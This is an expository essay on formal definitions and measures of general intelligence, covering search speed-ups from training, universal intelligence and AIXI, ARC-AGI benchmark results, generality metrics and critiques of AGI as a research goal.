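Let ℓ(h) be the number of bits that a model's probabilities assign to a solution h before training, and ℓ(h | D) the number after training on data D. If the solution takes the same number of steps in both cases, then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D).

For the program that went from 100 bits to 30, the right-hand side is 70, and the speed-up is 2⁷⁰. Achille and Soatto call this difference in length the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share. With the best possible compression, the difference is the amount by which the data reduces the solution's Kolmogorov complexity.

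They acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once proper time has been defined, but the result is still useful because it identifies which data will help. A trillion words of data give no speed-up if they don't make the solution more probable. A hint worth 10 bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. A prompt that spells out the whole plan removes the search, leaving only the time needed to carry out the plan. If training data makes the right solution less probable, the difference in the formula is negative and the search becomes slower.

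Achille and Soatto also prove that the number of bits saved can't exceed the complexity of the source that produces both the training data and the new tasks. Suppose a 50-bit program can describe that source completely. An untrained universal search could guess those 50 bits and then do everything that training would have taught it. Training can therefore make the search at most about 2⁵⁰ times faster, however much data there is.

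So learning speeds up search the most when the source is complex. This is consistent with simple patterns being easier to learn, because a large speed-up doesn't imply a short search. Training might reduce one solution from 20 bits to 10 and another from 100 bits to 60. The search for the second speeds up far more but would still take too long. There is less to learn in a simple world partly because its problems are easier to begin with.

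If the source had a fixed complexity, more data would eventually stop helping. Achille and Soatto argue that human writing behaves differently. According to a pattern called Hilberg's law, the information that two neighboring passages of n words share keeps growing as a power of n. They generalize the law and derive that, apart from a constant factor, training on n tokens saves

T^β − βT/n^(1−β) bits

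for a solution that takes T tokens, where β is about 0.8 for ordinary language. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, 100,000 tokens of training give about half of the greatest possible saving, and 100 million give about 87%. They consider these amounts far too low for a model trained from scratch, which has to see most facts several times before it can tell that they are useful. The formula also assumes that the solutions come from the same source as the training text, and a proof unlike anything in the literature might not.

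Training can reduce the number of steps too. A system that often needs a certain calculation can learn to do it in one step, or to call a tool for it, instead of writing out hundreds of steps, much as a mathematician cites a theorem instead of proving it again. Storing these routines takes memory, but Achille and Soatto expect the time saved to be worth it.

### Success without insight

If computing time doesn't matter, a model doesn't need to learn any of this. Achille and Soatto point out that chess and Go would then require no training, since following every line of play eventually finds the best move. Universal search would likewise eventually solve every task whose solutions can be checked.

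They calculate how much a model must learn to meet a given time limit. Suppose an untrained search needs 2⁶⁰ steps. With a limit of 2²⁰ steps, the model must get 40 bits of useful information from its training. With a limit of 2⁵⁰ steps, 10 bits are enough, and with 2⁶⁰ it needs none. They call the last case, where a model succeeds by brute force alone, the "savant regime". As companies give models more time and computing power, scores could keep rising while the models learn less that would help with other tasks.

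This is a warning about what might happen, illustrated with a sketched curve instead of an experiment. The calculation gives the minimum a model has to learn, but the model can learn more. Language models learn a great deal from predicting text before anyone rewards them for solving problems, and they don't lose that knowledge just because a task allows more time. Brute force also reaches its limits quickly, because even a much faster computer makes up for only a few missing bits.

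Achille and Soatto measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing power because of the savant regime. They also want training to penalize slow solutions, so that a model learns whatever shortens the search. The right penalty depends on the user, since someone with a medical emergency will accept much less delay than someone with an open problem in mathematics. They therefore want users to be able to set the balance when they use the system.

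The time penalty also helps with tasks that have a score but no known maximum, where there is no way to tell whether the best answer has been found. Suppose the penalty for another attempt is 1 point, and the attempt has a 10% chance of producing an answer worth 50 points and is otherwise worthless. If the best answer so far is worth z points, the expected gain is 0.1 × (50 − z), which equals the penalty when z is 40. The system should keep searching if z is below 40 and stop if it is above 40. To apply this rule, the system has to learn from experience to predict how well the next attempt will go. Even with this extension, the theory covers only tasks whose answers a program can check or score.

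### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a search of this general kind solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the formal verification took another 17. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic dispute the credit, alleging that OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their research (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem*, 2026). OpenAI denies the allegation.

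As in universal search, many attempts ran at once, nobody had to know in advance which would succeed, and a proof checker could confirm the result no matter how the agents had found it. But universal search could not have found the result in the same time. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second and each token took a trillion operations, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 2⁷⁷. Even if a blind search tested one candidate per operation, it would cover only the strings of up to about 77 bits, which is less than ten characters of text.

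A proof of this kind is far longer than that. The agents could find it only because their training, and whatever instructions they had, made the right steps far more probable than random ones. In Achille and Soatto's terms, nearly all the bits came from that training and those instructions, and the 88 hours of searching supplied the small remainder, without which the agents would have had no proof.

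The agents gain this speed but lose a guarantee that universal search provides. If universal search runs for 2ᵏ steps without success, no answer has a Kt below about k − 2. If 10,000 agents find nothing in 88 hours, the proof may be long and difficult, or it may be short but depend on an idea that their training made them unlikely to try.

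## Formal measures of generality that come in degrees

Comparing systems that solve different problems requires a rule for how much each problem counts. Of the three main rules researchers have proposed, the oldest gives more weight to success in simple environments than in complex ones. Another is based on how little experience a system needs to learn something new, and the third on whether it fails some of the easier tasks.

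### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their informal definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. In their setup, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each one. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, "one" is the best guess and wins half the time. If they aren't, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

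The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment can outweigh the others just by paying more.

An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. So full success in one 10-bit environment counts as much as full success in 1,024 environments of 20 bits. Complex environments still matter as a group because there are so many of them.

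Deep Blue would have a very low score, since chess is one fairly complex environment and it is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple agent that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation. This agent can't play chess, but it beats Deep Blue because it learns simple regularities in almost every environment. An agent that also remembers its last action does better still, for example in an environment that rewards alternating between two buttons. One that plans two steps ahead will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to get the reward for sliding down. So the formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order.

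The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had described several years earlier. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It gives every computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)).
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that this environment would have produced everything observed so far.
3. It considers every possible way of continuing, calculates the expected reward over all the weighted environments, and takes the first action of the best plan.

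Suppose both coins have come up heads twelve times in a row. Fair coins do this with probability (1/4)¹² = 2^(−24). AIXI will now assign a higher probability to two-headed coins than to fair ones, unless the two-headed coins take more than 24 extra bits to describe, and it will guess "two". Unlike universal search, AIXI also considers what it could learn from an action, so it can decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

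No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because both require Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. The reply is fair as far as computability goes, but universal intelligence depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas the standard definition of randomness picks out the same infinite sequences whichever machine is used.

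Being the best on average also doesn't make AIXI good at anything in particular when it starts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it already has a lot of information about roads.

### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

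Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can turn the best agent into one of the worst, even though the change alters program lengths by at most a constant.

Suppose AIXI, calculating with an ordinary reference machine, begins by pressing the left button. Suppose also that in one environment, pressing left first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and anything else leads to the maximum reward forever. Someone can design a universal machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight and divides the remaining 1% among all the others as before. By that machine's measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with the right button scores at least 0.99. The change needed is small, since cutting the other environments to 1% of their weight is equivalent to making their programs about seven bits longer.

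A similar construction can favor any computable agent. The designer gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts exactly as the favored agent would, and that gives no reward after the first deviation. On some machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

These machines also make AIXI perform badly if its builders use them to set its starting weights. AIXI will then imitate the favored agent as long as doing so brings some reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits when the favored agent gets only every third one right. AIXI copies it and does worse than random guessing. A single deviation would reveal that the punishment isn't real, but under those weights the expected loss from deviating always outweighs the expected gain.

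Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but here too there is no agreed test for naturalness. One researcher tried to rank universal machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but found that the method gives no stable answer. People could instead require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then they would have to choose the standard. Agreeing on one by convention, as people did with the meter, would not remove the problem, because changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, while changing the unit of length never changes which of two people is taller.

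Anyone who wants actual scores has to pick a machine anyway. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, chose a tiny programming language called BF, which has eight instructions, and added one that writes a random symbol. Their test works like this:

1. Generate a program at random, one instruction at a time, until the symbol for the end comes up. Discard programs that neither read nor write anything.
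2. Use the program as an environment. In each round it reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. If it runs for more than 1,000 steps in any round, discard it.
3. Run it twice, the second time with all rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.
4. Repeat with many programs and average the agent's rewards.

Short programs are sampled more often than long ones, so the sampling itself applies the weights without calculating Kolmogorov complexity. About 90% of the programs finish each round within the time limit.

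Legg and Veness acknowledge that much depends on the choice of language. A language built around lists would produce many environments with lists in them, and one built around logical rules would favor agents that are good at logic. A more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics to make the test resemble the real world. They expected the choice to matter for agents of limited ability, but not enough to make the test useless. For very powerful agents like AIXI, they thought it would hardly matter, provided the agents could practice on sample environments first. Practice does deal with the trap at the left button, since an agent that meets it in most of the samples will learn to press right. But the score then depends on how well the agent has adapted to the environments favored by whichever reference machine the testers chose.

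### Skill from little experience

Leike and Hutter point out that a table listing AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period would score nearly as well as AIXI itself. It seems wrong to call the table intelligent, because whoever wrote it worked out all the actions. François Chollet's measure is meant to deal with cases like this.

Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system acquires skill rather than by the skill itself, since engineers can get almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. The measure Chollet proposed gives a system more credit for reaching a given level of skill when the task requires it to generalize further, and less credit the more relevant knowledge it started with and the more experience it needed. If one person learns to win a new card game in ten rounds and another takes a thousand,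 the first counts as more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game. The table gets no credit because it had all of its skill from the start.

The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet devised to put this idea into practice. The foundation defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

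The first two versions are puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and each task in the second was solved by at least two members of the general public.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Each action is a piece of experience, so an AI that needs more actions than the baseline uses experience less efficiently than people do.

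AI systems now score close to the maximum on all three versions. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in ARC Prize's own contest, where programs have to run offline, the winning score on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Scores on the third version rose even faster.

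| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from Faisal. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that efficiency would still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

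Much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% in about six weeks came from the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on how long it thought, rising from 17.5% at the low setting to 38.6%, 54.8% and 62.7% at higher ones. These results look much more like gradual improvement than the crossing of a threshold.

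The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the higher score. It is right that the 99.9% score belongs to the model and its software together. But people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the version with memory seems no less fair a comparison.

More seriously, the test leaves out most of what Chollet's measure is supposed to count. The test counts actions within each game but not a model's earlier practice, which for a language model includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The foundation tries to limit this advantage by using unfamiliar games that need only very basic knowledge. But if a company trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model would need fewer actions and score higher, even though it should get less credit for each success on Chollet's measure.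 Nobody knows how to express a language model's prior knowledge as a number for the calculation.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who has worked on measuring intelligence since the 1990s, makes a related complaint in a 2026 paper. He argues that Chollet's theory plays no part in how the tests work, that people design most of the puzzles by hand, and that the puzzles' difficulty depends on how well humans do. ARC Prize therefore has to design a new version whenever AI catches up. The foundation doesn't dispute this and treats the changes as part of the plan. It had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

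### Solving everything up to a level

Hernández-Orallo bases a task's difficulty on search instead of human performance. He defines it as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find and check an acceptable way of doing the task. A task that takes about a thousand steps has a difficulty of 10 bits, and one that takes about a million has a difficulty of 20. A complex task isn't necessarily difficult in this sense. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that behaves in very elaborate ways but gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so it is not difficult at all.

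With tasks arranged by difficulty, it becomes possible to separate how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call the first capability and the second generality. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then

- capability Ψ is the area under the curve ψ(h),
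- M is the area under the curve h · ψ(h), which is larger when the successes are at higher difficulties,
- spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with ten in each one-bit range of difficulty from 0 to 10 bits. Agent A solves only the fifty easiest. Agent B solves five in each range, perhaps because it can do only tasks that involve numbers.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
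|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50 | 50 |
| Capability Ψ | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| M | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread S | 0 | 5 bits |
| Generality 1/S | infinite | 0.2 |

Both agents would score 50% on an ordinary test. On this measure, A is perfectly general up to its level, while B is a specialist because its successes on hard tasks don't make up for its failures on easy ones. An agent that solved only the fifty hardest tasks would have an even larger spread, about 7.1 bits.

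The raw figure can mislead when capability is very low. An agent that solved 1% of the tasks at every difficulty would have a spread of about 1, and so five times B's generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalized scale from −1 to 1. Agent A gets 1 on this scale, and any agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty gets 0, whether that rate is 1% or 50%.

Perfectly general agents are easy to compare. If two agents both have no gaps, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so nobody has to decide how much each task counts. Real systems, including the human and the bat, do have gaps, but the less spread they have, the less the comparison depends on the choice of tasks.

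The researchers applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs, using letter series like those in IQ tests. Two programs designed for series with regular numerical steps between letters had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that type but failed easy ones of other types. The people averaged 0.45 on the normalized scale, and the more capable people tended to be slightly more general. On another set of tasks, though, simple learning programs had about the same capability as the people and were more general.

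High generality alone isn't impressive, since an agent that could do all of the very easiest tasks and nothing else would have a perfect score. The main objection is that the score depends on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this themselves with 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. The most general program was a type of decision tree when they judged a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belong to other species, but a different type of program when they judged it by the number of conditions needed to classify the flower. Search effort is a less arbitrary scale than either, but it too depends on a reference machine.

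### An exam for language models

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) deals with that dependence by using a language model as the reference machine. The exam is a new version of the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. The original used letter series that were generated by short programs in a minimal language and had only one reasonable continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c was not acceptable, for example, because the next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the one before, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

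A list like the months of the year takes a long program on a minimal machine, although every adult knows it. A short phrase is enough to specify it to a language model. The new test therefore measures a description's length by its improbability under a reference language model, so a phrase with a probability of one in a million has a length of about 20 bits. The test items are sequences like H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The test adapts Kt by replacing programs with hints. A sequence's difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that allows the model to continue it, such as "chemical elements", plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes on the way.

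The items come from an automatic procedure:

1. A mid-sized language model invents a rule that combines a chosen number of facts to recall and operations to perform.
2. The procedure runs the rule several times and keeps it only if it gives the same sequence consistently.
3. The model looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If a rival is nearly as short as the original rule, the procedure shows more terms, until no such rival remains.
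4. A small reference model has to produce the continuation with the help of a hint. This confirms the answer and gives the difficulty in bits.
5. The system taking the exam sees the terms without a hint and has to get the next five all right.

Because the procedure starts from the answer, a weak model can generate problems that much stronger models fail to solve. The procedure produced 151 sequences with a 14-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3 as the reference. Of these, 107 were consistent, 71 of those had only one reasonable continuation, and 51 passed the last check.

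Twelve models took the exam, and their success fell steadily as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. According to the fitted curve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than two thirds of sequences up to about 129 bits and fewer than a third above 190, on an exam whose hardest sequence was 380 bits. The small open model OLMo-2-7B fell below a third of sequences solved at 10 bits. Across the ten models covered by a general index of AI capabilities, ability on this scale correlated fairly well with the index, at 0.76.

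So the difficulty scale predicts what models can solve, even models much stronger than the one that set the scale. But the bits can't measure the search effort of the models that took the exam, because GPT-5.6 Sol usually solved sequences rated at 129 bits, and no computer could run a search of 2¹²⁹ steps. Those sequences were evidently far easier for it, because its training had made the right rules much more probable than they are under Qwen3. The scale gives an upper bound on how hard a sequence is for Qwen3, since a hint that takes fewer bits may exist.

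The choice of reference model had a modest effect. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell below a third at 178 bits instead of 190. A smaller version of Qwen3 could confirm only 32 sequences, none hard enough to show where GPT-5.6 Sol starts to fail. Running time hardly mattered, since even a million tokens add only 20 bits. The hint's length in bits predicted success almost as well as the full measure, with a correlation of −0.78.

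Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the exam consists only of sequences, and that its English-language items rely heavily on Western culture. Few of its 51 items are at the top of the scale. The exam reports each model's level of ability but not its generality, though the models tended to fail on the same kind of sequence, one that required many operations and little recall. If that pattern holds up in a larger set, the models' abilities are less even than a single score in bits would suggest.

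### Universal search, a chess engine and a person

Nobody seems to have tested plain universal search on any of these measures, but most of its results follow from the definitions.

| | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Normalized generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | No score unless someone builds it into an agent | Potentially high on grid puzzles, very low in games | 1 on problems with a verifier |
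| Chess engine | Very low on ordinary machines | Close to zero | About 0 |
| Person | Unknown | The standard of comparison | 0.45 on letter series |

Universal search has no universal intelligence score because it produces answers for a verifier and doesn't act in an environment. A programmer could build an agent that always searched for the strategy that would have earned the most reward so far. It would do well in many simple environments, since the measure doesn't penalize computing time. But like the search in Schmidhuber's two-box example, it would never try anything just to learn from it.

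Universal search's score on Chollet's measure would depend on the type of task. In a grid puzzle, the examples can serve as the verifier, so universal search would look for a program that turns the first grid of each example into the second. With unlimited time it would find a short one, which would often be the right rule. It would count as extremely efficient because it started with almost no knowledge and saw only a few examples, even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. In a game, every program it tried would use up actions, so it would need far more of them than a person does.

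The third measure describes universal search better than "general" or "not general" alone, because it shows that universal search is perfectly general but can't do very much. A computer that runs it for a day at a billion steps per second can solve every checkable problem with a Kt of up to about 44 bits, and none above that. Its curve therefore drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, like Agent A's, because the measure defines difficulty by how long universal search takes. After a hundred years its capability would still be only about 59 bits.

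The chess engine does badly on all three. It can solve some very hard problems, but they make up a tiny share of the tasks at any level of difficulty, and it can't learn a new game. Even a system that learned chess by playing against itself scores low on Chollet's measure if it needed millions of games.

People are harder to rank. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms on universal intelligence, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. On the third measure, people score well below universal search because they make careless mistakes on easy tasks. They are at the top of Chollet's scale only because ARC Prize uses them as its standard.

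Of these scales, only ARC Prize's has a point where AGI might begin, which is the learning efficiency of the median person. Neither universal intelligence nor a capability in bits has a value that separates general systems from the rest. GPT-6 Astra has reached the median person's efficiency on nearly every level of ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is AGI.

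## Whether AGI can serve as a goal for research

Researchers can aim at something without knowing exactly where it begins. Medical researchers try to improve people's health, though nobody can say exactly when a patient becomes healthy. They can do this because they have good measures for parts of health, such as blood pressure, and mostly agree about which changes are improvements. So the lack of a sharp line between general systems and the rest doesn't rule out AGI as a goal, and it matters less than whether researchers can tell that they are getting closer.

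### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that humans are specialists, also think that AGI is a bad goal for the field. They say a useful definition must pass three tests:

- It must be feasible, meaning that someone could reach the goal at least in theory.
- It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to describe something general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress that suggests smaller goals along the way.

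They conclude that all the leading definitions fail. These include the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compares machines with a well-educated adult, and the levels of AGI that a group at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
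| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent | It centers on humans and omits physical tasks |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent | Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Google DeepMind group: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources can't support so much skill in advance |
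| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent, not assessable | It covers only some tasks, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

The verdicts on consistency assume that "general" means unlimited. If the word is comparative, as in "general hospital", these definitions are consistent. Even on the stricter reading, only the name is wrong, since Hendrycks and colleagues could call their target "human-level AI" and continue the same research. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names influence what people build, and that researchers who think of humans as general will aim to copy them, even though some of the most valuable tasks may be ones humans can't do. That is a good reason to choose a different target, but it doesn't show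 that the human-level one is inconsistent.

Their verdict on Legg and Hutter is also too harsh. Universal intelligence has no passing score, so an agent can always aim for a higher score without having to master every environment. Engineers have likewise long compared engines with a theoretical limit on efficiency that no real engine reaches. The real difficulty is that universal intelligence is hard to assess, because nobody can calculate it exactly and there is no agreed reference machine.

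OpenAI's definition is easier to assess than they suggest, because a sample can represent a very long list of tasks, as a poll of a thousand voters represents millions. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such sample, the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best system scored 2.5% when the index was released. Anthropic's Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of the company's Opus 4.8. Freelance projects leave out most of the economy, including nursing and management, but a larger sample could cover more of it.

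### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

Because they value the ability to learn over existing skills, they propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do important tasks that humans can't. It wouldn't need all these skills in advance, so it wouldn't have to divide its training among an endless list of tasks. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills.

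The word "useful" excludes infinitely many pointless tasks, such as memorizing random tables. But Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

The choice does affect the measurement, though. Suppose one system needs 1 day to learn to fold proteins and 100 days to learn to fold laundry, while another needs 10 days for each. If the tasks count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 10 days against 50.5. If proteins count for 95%, the first is faster, averaging about 6 days. Without a rule for how much each task counts, we can't tell which system is closer to SAI. SAI is therefore vague about which tasks matter, which is also its proponents' criticism of AGI.

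Speed alone is also a poor measure of adaptability. A system learns faster if it has more computers or has already practiced something similar. Chollet's measure gives less credit for learning that benefits from such practice, but theirs doesn't. They also don't set a deadline for learning a task. With unlimited time, universal search could learn to outperform people at every task where a better result exists and a program can check it, so it would meet much of the definition while being useless.

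A research group can deal with these problems by choosing the tasks, fixing the hardware and limiting practice. Speed of learning is then a good goal. Goldfeder and colleagues think this goal favors self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, for example by predicting the hidden part of a video. They also expect it to favor world models, which let a system predict the effects of its actions before acting. But a measure of speed is neutral between methods, so if language models turned out to learn new tasks fastest, SAI would favor them instead.

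### Phlogiston and word processors

Other critics would drop general intelligence without replacing it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the concept is a mistake similar to phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released. Chemists gave up phlogiston when oxygen explained burning better, including why metals gain weight when they burn. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on a physics blog, quotes Vallor's view that general intelligence "does not refer to anything real" and that a richer scientific account can better explain what the concept was meant to explain. Scientists now study many separate capabilities, and she thinks AI researchers should aim at the ones they want.

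The psychologist Alison Gopnik agrees that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and adds that abilities can conflict. According to Scientific American, her example is young children, whose fast-changing minds let them learn quickly and flexibly but also make them bad at long-term planning.

The comparison with phlogiston only partly fits psychology. Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, so no rival theory has prevailed as clearly as the oxygen theory did. The comparison fits machines better. The 4gravitons post lists properties that already describe a computing system in detail, such as its memory, its speed, how its algorithms scale with larger inputs, and how well its initial assumptions fit the world, and it is hard to see what the phrase "general intelligence" would add to them.

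However, the post then defends AGI as an economic term by comparing it to the word processor. Processing words isn't a single scientific capability either. Typewriters could do some of it before computers existed, and companies still pay people to write. Yet people know roughly what a word processor is, and it changed office work enormously without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Similarly, AGI could be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people for them. The tasks needn't have anything deep in common, as long as one product can do them.

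This is a reasonable answer to Vallor, but it makes AGI depend on much more than the machine. A system that costs $200 an hour might replace hardly anyone, while the same system at $2 an hour might replace millions. By this definition, the system could become AGI because electricity got cheaper. The definition may suit an investor, but it is less helpful to a researcher deciding what to work on, since lower prices, better marketing and changes in the law would all count as progress.

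### North stars and milestones

In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to the term's effect on the field. They describe six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when engineers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what the system is for and how to test it. They recommend pursuing many goals at once, each more specific than AGI.

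The first trap is clearly real, given how differently OpenAI and Hassabis define AGI. The advice to be specific is harder to assess, because researchers who aimed for breadth have often done better at particular tasks than those who aimed at the tasks directly. Language models learned to translate, program and prove theorems largely by training on text of every kind. A field with only specific goals might have taken much longer to discover that this works, though researchers still needed specific tests to find out.

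Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will suddenly transform the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked. If a company announced that it had built AGI, other businesses would still need years to find uses for it and reorganize their work.

They are probably right that an announcement would change little. But gradual improvement in quality can lead to fairly abrupt changes in use. When a single mistake ruins a job, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of acceptable results. If many jobs are like this, employers could start using AI for a lot of them within a short time.

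### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in Nature that current language models are already AGI. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The researchers concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognize clear cases, for example that a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

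They argue that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human level. No individual person is perfect or can do everything, yet we credit people with general intelligence after talking to them and seeing them solve a few problems.

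They divide the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a separate experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

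In February they considered the first two tiers complete. Since then, OpenAI's agents have found the Navier–Stokes proof, which is strong evidence for the third tier, at least in mathematics.

Philosophers who replied on Daily Nous mostly objected to the standard, not to the evidence. Tim Maudlin argued that intelligence can't consist only in producing the right answers, because a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, so it is a poor explanation of how any real machine works, but his argument doesn't depend on its being one. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good answers can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and the four disagree about.

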